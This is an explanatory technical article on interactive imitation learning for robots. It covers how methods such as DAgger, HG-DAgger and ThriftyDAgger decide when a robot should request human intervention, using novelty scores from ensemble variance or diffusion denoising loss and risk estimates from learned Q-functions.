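# Novelty and risk signals for requesting human intervention in imitation learning

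## Why would a learning robot ask a person to take over?

Imitation learning programs a robot by example. A person performs a task repeatedly, usually by steering the robot through it, and a learning algorithm fits a function, called the policy, that copies what the person did. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in the robot's observations and outputs the next action. This approach suits skills that engineers find hard to write down as rules. But the policy never copies the person perfectly, and its errors can lead the robot into situations that the person never showed it how to get out of.

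One remedy is to let the robot hand control to a person partway through the task and then learn from what the person does. Either a person or a rule has to decide when this happens. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for help when its situation is novel (unlike what the person demonstrated) or risky (the robot will probably fail if left alone).

### A ring and a cylinder

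The main test in *ThriftyDAgger* is peg insertion, a small simulated task. A robot arm must grasp a ring that starts in a random position and thread it over a fixed cylinder. Grasping the ring and placing it over the cylinder are both bottlenecks, steps that every successful attempt must include and that tolerate little error. Between them, the arm moves through open air, where a slightly different path does no harm.

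The task also illustrates the field's basic terms. A state is the complete situation at one instant, here a list of 51 numbers covering the arm's joint angles and the ring's position and orientation. An action is five numbers that control how the gripper moves sideways, forwards, and up or down, turns about the vertical axis, and opens or closes. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the ring is on the cylinder or after 175 actions. The goal set is all the states that count as success, here every state with the ring over the cylinder. The robot can check whether a state is in the goal set, but it gets no partial credit for coming close.

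The supervisor is the person whose behaviour the robot imitates and who takes over when asked. In some experiments, a trained program plays this part. For peg insertion, the supervisor uses a keyboard, and the simulator pauses until they press a key. This is convenient, but it would not be possible with a real car in motion.

### Why a cloned policy drifts

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning: record demonstrations, train the policy on them by ordinary supervised learning, and give no help afterwards. It is an old idea. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace its use in driving back to ALVINN, a small neural network of the late 1980s that turned camera images into steering angles. Training makes the following average as small as possible, where s₁ to s_N are the recorded states, π_r is the robot's policy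 and π_h is the supervisor's:

(1/N) · Σ ‖π_r(s_n) − π_h(s_n)‖²

The squared distance inside the sum is the action discrepancy at one state, but the sum covers only states the supervisor visited. Suppose the robot closes its gripper a few millimetres off centre, so that the ring hangs at a tilt. If the supervisor never carried a tilted ring, the training data has no example of how to handle one. The network still outputs an action, probably a poor one, and the next state is even less like those in the training data. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the robot reaches by its own actions is called distribution shift. In the peg insertion experiments, a policy cloned from 45 demonstrations threaded the ring in only 24 of 100 trials.

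*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites what became the standard bound on how fast such errors accumulate. If the policy errs with probability ε in states that the supervisor visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over an episode of T steps. This is because each of the T steps carries a chance ε of a first error, and one error can lead the robot into unfamiliar states where it keeps making mistakes for the rest of the episode, which is up to T steps. With T = 175 and one error per thousand steps, a robot that always stayed in familiar states would make about 0.2 mistakes per episode, while the bound allows about 31. Some problems do reach this worst case, but many tasks surely lead to fewer mistakes.

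Theorists have since argued over how bad the worst case is. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that with a logarithmic training loss and a deterministic supervisor, the error need not grow with the length of the task. This result is useful mainly for problems with discrete choices, such as picking the next word, where a policy can match its supervisor exactly. A robot's actions are continuous, so they are always slightly off. For such systems, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with task length, even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself.

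More elaborate policies can escape that result. Simchowitz and colleagues find that diffusion policies, which build an action by removing noise from a random guess, do better in simulation, and that action chunking, in which the robot commits to several actions at a time, helps further. Neither eliminates the problem. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small action errors into twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether they grew or shrank. Errors clearly shrank in few states, and growth was common where the measurement was conclusive. Letting the policy replan seldom turned growth into shrinkage.

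### Labels from the states the robot visits

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same 2010 paper, goes after the cause. If the robot is going to end up in states the supervisor never visited, then the supervisor's advice should cover those states too. The procedure is a loop:

1. The supervisor gives demonstrations, and the algorithm trains a first policy on them.
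2. The robot runs the policy, and the algorithm logs every state it reaches.
3. The supervisor gives the correct action for each logged state.
4. The algorithm adds these pairs to all the earlier data, retrains the policy on the whole, and goes back to step 2.

In early rounds, the supervisor's action can also replace the robot's at some randomly chosen steps, which keeps a poor first policy from filling the dataset with states that a competent robot would never reach. After a round or two, the training data includes tilted rings paired with the correct response.

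The theoretical benefit is a bound on extra mistakes of roughly uTε instead of T²ε, where ε is now the error on states the learner itself visits. The factor u is the most extra mistakes a single wrong action can cause if the supervisor handles everything after it. If the supervisor could correct a mistake within a few steps, u is small and extra mistakes grow only in proportion to T. The guarantee is weakest for tasks where one mistake can ruin the episode, because u can then be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Physical AI*, add that the guarantee also depends on assumptions about the learning algorithm and gives no definite guarantee for a finite amount of data.

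The practical problem with DAgger is its third step, in which the supervisor has to label every state the robot visits. In Zhang and Cho's driving experiments, that meant labeling as many as 390,000 states in a round, which was feasible because the supervisor was a program. The peg insertion experiments ran for 10,000 steps per method, so DAgger would have required a person at a keyboard to make 10,000 decisions.

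Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argued in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that the labels also get worse when a person supplies them this way. People steer by feeling how the machine responds. If it carries out only some or none of their commands, the controls seem to lag, and people change how they steer to compensate. The policy then learns the distorted behaviour. In the paper's simulated driving tests, DAgger's results became unstable in later rounds, as the person's share of control shrank. Kelly and colleagues suspected that this effect was the cause, but they did not isolate it.

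### Letting the person decide

In HG-DAgger, the policy drives while a human supervisor watches. When the supervisor judges that the robot has entered an unsafe state, they take over, steer back to safety, and keep sole control until they choose to return it. On the test car, turning the steering wheel took control and pressing a button gave it back. The algorithm records the supervisor's actions only while they have control.

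Each period of human control is an intervention, and the state-action pairs it yields are called online labels to distinguish them from the initial demonstrations. Interactive imitation learning is imitation learning in which the supervisor corrects the robot while it is acting. The gate is the rule that determines who is in control at each moment. HG-DAgger is human-gated because a person watches the robot and decides when to step in.

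Human gating is still used. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which describes a robot model for folding clothes, uses a pipeline based on HG-DAgger because this approach collects corrections around the policy's failures without making anyone label states continuously.

Human gating requires the supervisor to watch all the time, including the long stretches when the robot needs no help. Kelly and colleagues concede in a footnote that the method does not suit settings where a person cannot spot and react to danger quickly. Handing control back is also difficult because the supervisor has to guess how the robot will behave next. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, say human gating is hard to extend to fleets because one person cannot closely watch a warehouse full of robots.

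### Letting the robot ask

In a robot-gated method, the robot rather than the supervisor decides when to request an intervention. It runs a test on its own situation and asks for help when the test fails, so the supervisor can do other work in the meantime. Li and colleagues (2026) write that the robot in such methods asks for help when its policy is likely to fail, judged by action disagreement, estimated risk or policy uncertainty.

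The robot must decide whether to ask for help without knowing what the supervisor would do. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) splits the gate into two functions. The first decides whether to call the supervisor using only the state and the robot's proposed action, so the request relies on a prediction. The second decides whether the supervisor should continue, and it can use a measured comparison because the supervisor's action is available by then.

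SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho published in 2016, hands control to the supervisor when it predicts a large action discrepancy. A second network, trained alongside the policy, predicts whether the robot's action in each state would differ from the supervisor's by more than a fixed threshold. Zhang and Cho set the threshold so that about a fifth of their initial driving examples counted as unsafe.

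*LazyDAgger* uses the same trigger as SafeDAgger but a stricter condition for returning control to the robot. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) observed that SafeDAgger's classifier often switches control back and forth, because it can label the robot safe again after a step or two. In LazyDAgger, the robot regains control only when the actual discrepancy between its action and the supervisor's falls below a second, lower threshold.

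*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains several networks on the same task and lets the robot act only if the squared distance between the networks' average action and the supervisor's action is at most τ and the variance among the networks' actions is at most χ. Otherwise, the supervisor acts.

Checking the first of those conditions requires the supervisor's action. Menda and colleagues point out that the comparison matters only where the variance test passes, but where it fails the supervisor has to act anyway. A supervisor must therefore be available throughout, and *CubeDAgger* (2025), which builds on the method, describes the supervisor as providing an action at every time step. Only the variance test can run without the supervisor, and later robot-gated methods adopted it as a measure of novelty.

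A robot can ask for help needlessly or too late. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) study exploring robots rather than imitation learning. They note that needless requests wear the operator down, while late ones can leave a failure that nobody can undo. They also found reason to doubt that intervention is always useful, since operators differ in skill and some interventions achieve nothing.

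Action discrepancy is a poor guide to which of these mistakes the robot is about to make. Menda and colleagues objected that SafeDAgger's single threshold is too cautious far from danger or too lax close to it. In peg insertion, for example, the robot and supervisor may propose quite different movements halfway across the table, and both would get the ring to the cylinder. Just above the cylinder, a small difference can wedge the ring against its side. A useful gate has to distinguish these two places before the supervisor intervenes, without asking for help so often that the supervisor might as well have watched the whole time. Which states warrant a request, and does asking there produce a better robot?

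## How can the learner tell that a state is unlike what the supervisor showed it?

The learner can reasonably ask for help in states that the supervisor's data doesn't cover, such as when the ring tilts. The novelty of a state is its distance from the states in that data, and the hard part is measuring this distance in a way that reflects what matters to the task.

The learner can find the most similar recorded state and compute how different it is from the current one. Some older methods do this, but *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* notes that they struggle when observations have many dimensions. A shadow across the table changes thousands of pixels in a camera image without affecting the task. A distance computed from pixels would rank it as more novel than a ring hanging a few degrees off level, which changes far fewer pixels but can ruin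 the attempt.

ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, detects novelty less directly, using EnsembleDAgger's variance test, which measures how much the actions chosen by several networks differ.

### Five networks and their disagreement

For peg insertion, the method works like this:

1. Start from the supervisor's recorded state-action pairs (2,687 of them at the outset) and make five bootstrapped samples. Bootstrapping means drawing pairs at random and putting each one back before the next draw, so a sample contains some pairs several times and misses others. A sample as large as the original misses about 37% of the pairs.
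2. Train one neural network on each sample to copy the supervisor's actions. All five networks have the same design.
3. While the robot is acting, feed the current state to all five networks. Each outputs an action of five numbers.
4. For each of those five numbers, compute the variance across the networks.
5. Average the five variances.

If a_kj is the j-th number in network k's action, and ā_j is the mean of that number over the networks, the score is:

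Novelty(s) = (1/5) · Σ_j [ (1/5) · Σ_k (a_kj − ā_j)² ]

The table below gives a worked example with invented numbers for two states. In the familiar state, the gripper is carrying a level ring towards the cylinder. In the novel state, the ring has slipped and hangs from one edge. Every output lies between −1 and 1.

| Action component | Five outputs, familiar state | Variance | Five outputs, novel state | Variance |
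|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.00020 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, −0.1, 0.4 | 0.056 |
| Forwards | 0.30, 0.31, 0.29, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.00004 | 0.1, 0.3, −0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.080 |
| Up or down | 0.02, 0.00, 0.04, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.00020 | −0.4, 0.2, 0.4, −0.2, 0.0 | 0.080 |
| Turn | 0.10, 0.13, 0.07, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.00036 | 0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.7, 0.0 | 0.128 |
| Gripper | 0.90, 0.90, 0.92, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.00016 | 0.9, 0.7, −0.2, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.164 |
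| **Novelty (average)** | | **0.00019** | | **0.10** |

The slipped ring scores about 500 times higher, so any threshold between the two scores would separate them. But averaging can hide an important disagreement. If the networks had disagreed only about the gripper, the score would have been 0.033, a third as large, even though whether to let go of the ring may be the only decision that matters.

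The five networks disagree more on states further from the training data because training pulls their outputs towards the supervisor's action only around the examples. Elsewhere, each network extrapolates from its own sample of the data and, usually, its own random starting weights, so their outputs differ. After each episode, the networks train again on data that now includes the supervisor's corrections, so a state that the supervisor has dealt with should gradually stop looking novel.

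The method also avoids the problem with pixels, because it compares actions. In a second experiment by Hoque and colleagues, a surgical robot routed a cable around four pegs. Each observation was a colour image of 12,288 numbers, but each action had only two, so the score was the average of two variances. A shadow raises the score only if it changes the actions the networks output.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

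The networks may still agree in an unfamiliar state, because they share a design and any two of their samples have about 40% of the recorded pairs in common. If all five learn to place the ring using only the gripper's position, tilting the ring changes none of their outputs, so the variance stays low and the robot continues without asking for help.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* plots EnsembleDAgger's variance during two drives in the MetaDrive driving simulator, one by a novice agent and one by a proficient agent, and marks when the supervisor would step in. At one point, the car in front suddenly swerves right and the supervisor judges that the agent needs help, but the variance stays below the threshold. At another, the agent is taking a curve that the supervisor expects it to handle, but the variance rises above the threshold and triggers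 a request.

The paper blames the fixed threshold. But if the threshold was the same on both drives, the variance must have been lower at the swerve than on the curve, so any threshold low enough to catch the swerve would also have triggered an unneeded request for help on the curve. Resetting the threshold as the agent improved might have helped.

This pair of drives was chosen as an illustration, and its curves are averages over 20 steps, which would flatten a brief spike. The paper also has broader evidence of missed requests, from states in which the supervisor, a trained program, braked or turned sharply. In such states, agents that learned with EnsembleDAgger or ThriftyDAgger kept deviating from the supervisor for longer than agents that learned with the paper's own gate. The paper's explanation is that variance is low in states the agent meets often, including those where it still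 acts wrongly.

### When there is more than one right action

Networks can also disagree because the supervisor had more than one good action to choose from. Suppose a robot must move a block diagonally but can push it only parallel to the table's sides. Pushing right first and pushing up first are equally good, and a person may do either.

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how to share a few supervisors among many robots. They ran into this problem in a physical test, where four robot arms pushed blocks while two people helped over the internet. Sending help to the most uncertain robots raised the return on human effort (roughly, successes per unit of human time) less than it had in simulation, where trained programs played the supervisors. Their explanation was that a person may pick arbitrarily among several suitable actions, so a robot can be highly uncertain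 about which one to take without needing help.

In this test they used the entropy of a single classifier's output instead of ensemble variance, because the robot had only four possible pushes. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the options. If the classifier learns perfectly that the person pushes right half the time and up half the time, its entropy is one bit, out of a maximum of two bits for four options. More demonstrations would not lower it. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it, and the simulated tasks (such as humanoid walking) differed from block pushing in much more than who supervised.

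With continuous actions, the effect depends on the kind of network. If the supervisor steers left around an obstacle in half the demonstrations and right in the other half, a network that outputs a single action and trains on squared error does best by outputting the average, which is straight ahead. All five networks learn roughly this action, so the variance is low, and the robot drives into the obstacle without asking for help.

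Diffusion policies can represent both routes separately. This fixes the averaging but gives an ensemble the opposite problem, because five such policies may choose different sides. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) shows this with a toy task in which an agent travels around a circle to a goal, either clockwise or counterclockwise. The ensemble's spread distinguished the two paths from unfamiliar ground, but the policies also disagreed at the fork, even though the demonstrations covered it well.

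Forks in the training data can also make a gate miss real novelty elsewhere, because they raise any threshold set from the variances in that data. Lee and colleagues think this happened in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. The demonstrations came from two programs that tended to rotate the block in opposite directions. An ensemble of diffusion policies requested help in only 29% of the episodes that the robot would have failed. With demonstrations from just one of the programs, it requested help in every failing episode, but also in 89% of the successful ones. It was therefore a poor guide to failure with either set of demonstrations.

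*PATO* (2022), a system that helps one person collect demonstrations on several robots, estimates how unfamiliar a state is separately from uncertainty about the task. It approximates unfamiliarity with ensemble variance. The robot continues alone only if both estimates are low. It therefore still stops at a state with several possible next steps if the choice is unclear, without having to classify that state as unfamiliar.

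### Scores from a diffusion policy's own denoising

A diffusion policy offers other ways to measure uncertainty, without training five copies. During training, the algorithm takes a demonstrated sequence of actions, adds a known amount of random noise, and trains the network to work out from the observation and the noisy actions what was added. The squared error of that prediction is the denoising loss. Diff-DAgger uses this same loss as its score while the robot is acting:

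1. The policy produces a plan, a short sequence of actions, for the current observation.
2. The algorithm makes 512 noisy versions of this plan, using different random noise and different noise levels.
3. The network tries to recover the noise in each version, and the algorithm averages the squared errors.
4. If the average is higher than nearly all the losses on the training data, usually for two steps in a row, the robot asks for help.

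At a fork, the robot has already settled on one plan, such as the clockwise route. The training data contains clockwise routes from this spot, so the network should denoise the plan well and the loss stays low, even if another copy of the policy might have gone the other way. The score measures how well the actions fit the observation, so it responds to unfamiliar observations and strange actions, but it should not respond merely because the robot has a choice.

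In the toy task, the loss separated the fork from unfamiliar ground, as Lee and colleagues intended. When they trained on both block-rotating programs, Diff-DAgger asked for help in all the failing episodes, compared with 29% for the ensemble, but it also asked needlessly in 48% of the successful ones. In principle, the loss could also be low for a bad plan, because it is computed on a plan that the network itself produced. When the robot had to insert a charger into a socket, Diff-DAgger missed 32% of failing episodes, though the ensemble missed 78%.

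*Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025) also uses the denoising network. Its method, which later work calls UCF, applies to policies that output positions for the robot's hand. UCF samples many positions near the hand's current one and passes each to the network as if it were a nearly finished action. For each position, the network returns a vector pointing towards where the policy would move the hand. If the vectors all point the same way, the policy has one clear target.

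The method then sorts the arrows into clusters, choosing the number of clusters that fits best, and computes:

Uncertainty = D + α · V

D is the average difference in direction between clusters, calculated as one minus the cosine of the angle between their mean arrows. For two clusters, it is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. V is the average spread within clusters, and α is a small constant.

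He et al. separated the two terms because simpler measures had failed. They tried the plain variance of the policy's output in a task where the robot had to place one cup inside another. The variance was highest early on, as the arm approached the first cup, which it could pick up reliably. It was low during the insertion, where the robot tended to fail, because the outputs had by then split into two groups with little spread within each.

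So D is large at a fork, where Diff-DAgger's score is meant to stay low. He and colleagues acknowledge that their score rises even when the policy knows how to carry out every option. This is a fault only if the person doesn't care which option the robot takes. In one of their tasks, the robot had learned to open any of three drawers, but its input didn't indicate which one the person wanted. Without help, it opened the bottom drawer in 85% of trials, the middle one in 15% and the top one never. When it requested help at the moment of choice, the person could steer the arm towards the right drawer, and the robot then finished the task itself. The same request would waste the person's time in the case of the diagonal block, where either push would do.

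The score mainly captures uncertain actions, and it can detect unfamiliar observations only if they scatter the arrows. This happened when a robot that had learned to lift a red cube was given hammers, hooks and round nuts. It could not lift any of these on its own, and it asked for help when the gripper was close to the object. The person cannot tell from the score whether the trouble is a new object, a blocked view or an open choice of action, and He and colleagues list this as a limitation.

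He and colleagues report that their robot needed less human help to succeed every time than robots using ThriftyDAgger or Diff-DAgger. With the cups, for example, it needed an average of 5.4 steps of human control, compared with 21.2 for ThriftyDAgger and 32.0 for Diff-DAgger. This is weak evidence against ensemble novelty as a signal, because they also found that ThriftyDAgger's novelty score rose at sensible moments, including when the robot was placing the first cup in the second. They attribute its extra requests to a weaker underlying policy, which forced them to set a low threshold.

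### Looking only at the observation

A score can also leave out actions. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, propose logpZO, which uses only the observation (features extracted from camera images and the robot's own state). They designed it to detect failures during a run, and Li and colleagues later adapted it to decide when to request help.

The score relies on flow matching, a way of training a network to move points from one distribution to another. Here, it learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise. In training, the algorithm pairs an observation O with a random noise vector Z, picks a point somewhere on the straight line between them, and trains the network f to predict the direction Z − O. For a new observation, it takes a single step along the predicted direction and measures the squared distance of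 the result from the origin:

Z_O = O + f(O, 0)

score = ‖Z_O‖²

A familiar observation should land fairly near the origin, where the training noise is concentrated, while an unfamiliar one tends to land further out because the network's prediction for it is unreliable.

Of the scores discussed here, this one is closest to the literal meaning of novelty. It doesn't take the robot's possible actions into account, so it is unaffected by a familiar state where the robot could take several actions. For the same reason, it cannot flag a bad action in a familiar state until the action has changed what the robot observes. In one simulated task, the score jumped when a square nut slipped out of the gripper. That is useful for stopping a failed run, but a person who takes over then has to repair the mistake because it is too late to prevent it.

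Xu and colleagues found that the learned scores sometimes depended on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, and made little use of the images. Unfamiliar observations also do not always lead to failure. Xu and colleagues gave a green towel to a robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey ones. It still succeeded in 52% of 50 trials with a diffusion policy, and in 76% with a policy based on flow matching. Yet when the alarm threshold was set using only runs in familiar conditions, most of the scores they tested flagged too many successful runs, and some flagged nearly all of them. The researchers suggest that some of these successes were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. That may be fair, but a supervisor who only needs the spill gone would probably still count them as successes.

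Even in simulation, with the best score chosen for each task, balanced accuracy averaged only about 76%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag, so guessing would give 50%.

Li and colleagues (2026) have since tested ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger, UCF and logpZO as failure detectors on the same four simulated household tasks. logpZO was competitive at some settings that favoured early alarms, but none of the four did well consistently. Li and colleagues also note that such scores depend on a particular policy, so they need recalibrating whenever the policy learns something new. Their own gate estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, rather than novelty, and asks for help when that estimate falls or stops rising. At its best setting, it reached a balanced accuracy of at least 96% on every task, though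 they chose its settings from 3,600 combinations and adjusted only one parameter for each competing method.

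## How can the learner tell that it is likely to fail or get stuck?

A robot can be in a familiar state and still be about to fail. Every demonstration of peg insertion includes the moment when the ring is just above the cylinder, so the data covers it well, but a slightly inaccurate policy may jam the ring there repeatedly. Hoque and colleagues' project page shows two episodes from early in ThriftyDAgger's training. In one, the robot misses its grasp and reaches a state novel enough to trigger a request. In the other, the ring starts in a position that the early policy handles badly, and the estimated risk triggers the request.

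Risk here means the estimated probability that the robot, acting alone from its current state, will fail to reach the goal. Risk is harder to estimate than novelty because it depends on what happens over the rest of the episode.

### The chance of reaching the goal

ThriftyDAgger estimates this probability with a Q-function, a tool from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). A Q-function takes a state and an action and predicts the total reward that will follow. In this case, the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal set:

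Q(s_t, a_t) = E[ G(s_t) + γ·G(s_t+1) + γ²·G(s_t+2) + … ]

G(s) is 1 if the state s is in the goal set and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the ways the episode could continue if the robot takes action a_t now and follows its own policy afterwards. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The risk of a state is then:

Risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, π_r(s))

The expected sum of rewards can be read as a probability of success because the episode ends as soon as the ring is on the cylinder, so at most one reward in the sum is nonzero. If the robot reaches the goal after K steps, the sum is γ^K, and if it never does, the sum is 0. With γ equal to 1, the sum would be 1 for every success and 0 for every failure, so its average would be the probability of success. If episodes continued after success, the sum would be 20 for a ring that stayed on the cylinder for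 20 steps, and the average would no longer be a probability.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about a function that predicts accidents instead of successes. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) gives a version for robots that plan by searching possible futures. If an attempt ends when it first enters a goal set or a failure set, its expected return equals the probability of reaching the goal first.

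Peg insertion episodes also end after 175 actions, and the formula doesn't account for this limit. The 51 numbers that describe a state don't include the time elapsed, so a well-placed ring gets the same risk estimate with five actions left as with 100, even though the robot may run out of time when only five are left.

### What the discount factor does

Because γ is below 1, Q is a little lower than the true probability, and the gap grows with the distance to the goal. Hoque and colleagues set γ to 0.9999. Assuming a perfectly accurate Q, the table compares this value with 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning.

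| Situation | Risk at γ = 0.9999 | Risk at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain success, 10 steps away | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Certain success, 100 steps away | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Certain success, 175 steps away | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 50% chance of success, 10 steps away | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps gets a higher risk estimate than one with a 50% chance of succeeding in 10. Successful attempts at peg insertion took roughly 100 actions, so a gate using this discount factor could request help at the start of an episode merely because the cylinder was far away. With a discount factor of 0.9999, distance alone adds at most about 0.02 to the risk estimate, and nearly all the rest reflects the chance of failing.

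### Training the estimate

The true probability of success is unknown for almost every state, so the network learns it indirectly, from its own estimate for the next state. Hoque and colleagues minimise this loss over recorded transitions, each of which consists of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed:

Loss = ½ · [ Q(s_t, a_t) − ( G(s_t) + (1 − G(s_t)) · γ · Q(s_t+1, π_r(s_t+1)) ) ]²

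For each transition, training works like this:

1. If s_t is in the goal set, the target for Q is 1.
2. Otherwise, the algorithm computes which action the robot's current policy would take in the next state, s_t+1.
3. It looks up the network's present estimate for that state and action and multiplies it by 0.9999. This is the target.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to bring Q(s_t, a_t) closer to the target.

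Goal states therefore start with a target of 1, and the values of the states just before them move towards 0.9999. High values then spread backwards along the paths that lead to success. The network's last layer keeps every output between 0 and 1.

The second step lets the algorithm learn about the robot from the supervisor's data. If the supervisor centres the ring over the cylinder, the target for that transition is the value of letting the robot continue from there, even though the supervisor finished the job in the recording. Old data also stays useful after the policy changes, because the algorithm recomputes the robot's next action with the new policy.

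The paper gives two accounts of which transitions train Q. The passage that introduces the loss mentions only those collected by the supervisor, in demonstrations and interventions. The later overview and the pseudocode add transitions collected by the robot. The implementation details fit the second account, since they describe test episodes that the robot ran to supply data for Q. A competent supervisor rarely leaves a ring jammed on the cylinder, so supervisor data alone would include few of the states where the robot fails, and the network would have little data for predicting what the robot's different actions lead to.

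In peg insertion, the robot ran 10 new test episodes every 2,000 steps of training. In the cable-routing task, it ran five every 500 steps. The peg-insertion tests seem to be in addition to the 10,000 training steps each method received, because the 4,153 supervisor actions and 5,847 robot actions that Hoque and colleagues count during training already total 10,000. Five rounds of tests, or 50 episodes, could take up to 8,750 more robot actions. They take little effort in simulation, but on a real robot somebody may have to put the ring back 50 times.

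Goal states are also rare in the data. If each of the 30 initial demonstrations ended in one goal state, goal states made up about 1% of the 2,687 recorded states, and a failed test episode contains none. Hoque and colleagues therefore made sure that 10% of the transitions in each training batch, or five of 50, contained a goal state. Otherwise, many batches would include no transition with a target of 1, and the high values would take longer to spread.

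### How accurate does it have to be?

Hoque and colleagues argue that ThriftyDAgger's Q-function needs much less data than learned Q-functions are reputed to need, because it only has to distinguish risky states from the rest. In reinforcement learning, the robot uses Q to choose its actions, so Q has to rank actions that differ only slightly, and the robot tends to pick actions whose value Q overestimates. ThriftyDAgger's policy instead learns by copying the supervisor, and the robot uses Q only to decide whether to ask for help. An error in Q changes that decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold.

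This is reasonable for most of the task, but less so at a bottleneck, where both the robot and the gate have to make their finest distinctions. The positions of a centred ring and one about to jam may differ by only a few millimetres, and neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

*Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024) describes a monitor that predicts whether a robot's policy can reach its goal safely and, if not, proposes a different goal. Its learned value function was right about 95% of the time in a navigation task but only 75% in a manipulation task. The paper suggests that the manipulation task was harder because it had many more dimensions and involved grasping. These figures are for a different method and different tasks, so they are only weak evidence of ThriftyDAgger's accuracy, but they suggest that success in manipulation can be hard to predict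 even as a yes-or-no question.

### What being stuck looks like

Hoque and colleagues illustrate a risky state with a ring wedged against the side of the cylinder. The policy pushes down, the ring doesn't move, and the next state is almost the same as the last. The policy chooses its action from the state alone, so it pushes down again, and it can keep doing so until the episode reaches its action limit. The robot's chance of success is close to zero, so an accurate estimate of risk would be close to 1.

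However, the estimate doesn't take earlier steps into account. The network gives the same output for a ring that has been wedged for 50 steps as for one that has just become wedged in the same position, so it has to detect from the position alone that the attempt is likely to fail.

It is not obvious how the network would learn this. The following is an inference from the published loss, not a result in the paper. If a wedged state leads exactly back to itself, its training target is its current value times the discount factor, 0.9999. Even if every update hit the target exactly, the value would fall by only 0.01% each time, and halving it would take about 6,900 updates. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would take 69. The higher discount factor makes Q easy to read as a probability, but it also means that training lowers the estimate for a dead end very slowly.

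The loss also has no example whose target is 0. A low value for the wedged ring must therefore come largely from the network generalising from other states, or from a low value before training that never rose. That may be good enough for a gate, even though the values aren't reliable probabilities. If training raises the values along successful paths more than the value for the wedged ring, the ring will still rank among the riskiest states, even if its estimated chance of success is far too high.

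Labelling failures explicitly would give the network low values to learn from. *Asking for Help* (2023) does this for a cloned policy. It records the robot's attempts, assigns 1 to a success and −1 to a failure, and trains a value function on the discounted results. ThriftyDAgger could similarly set the target to 0 whenever an episode runs out of time.

### Predicting accidents instead of failure

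Risk can also mean the probability of violating a constraint, such as hitting a wall or dropping an object. Thananjeyan and colleagues estimate this in Recovery RL, and ThriftyDAgger's loss takes its form from theirs. If c_t is 1 when the state at time t violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, then:

Q_risk(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) · γ_risk · E[ Q_risk(s_t+1, a_t+1) ]

The structure is the same as before, except that the value function predicts violations instead of goals, so a high value is bad. When the value for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a second policy trained to reduce the danger takes over. A smaller discount factor can be useful here because it makes the estimate respond mainly to violations in the near future.

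The robot needs examples of accidents to train such an estimate. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues steered the robot towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which an arm had to remove one block without toppling others, they added random noise to its movements near the block. They collected 20,000 transitions this way, although 1,000 were enough for good performance. Leaving out this early training hurt performance much more than stopping later updates.

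Recovery RL is a reinforcement learning method in which no person takes over. But Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The estimate had detected the danger, but the recovery policy had failed to avert it. The researchers suggest a robot could use the same signal to call a human supervisor.

In Fleet-DAgger, Hoque and colleagues allocate human help among robots using a rule called C.U.R., for constraint, uncertainty and risk. Robots that have violated a constraint come first, because they sit idle until a person resets them. Robots that are highly uncertain about their action come next, followed by those with a high probability of violating a constraint. During an initial period, the rule gives no priority to robots that need a reset, so that people spend their time on demonstrations that improve the policy.

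In the simulated tasks, a violation meant that a humanoid robot fell over, a four-legged robot landed on its torso or knees, or a robot hand dropped a cube. Hoque and colleagues collected examples by running a cloned policy and waiting for it to fail. This produced 376 violations in 19,625 transitions for the humanoid, but only 47 in 19,954 for the hand. They sampled the data so that violations made up 25% of each training batch.

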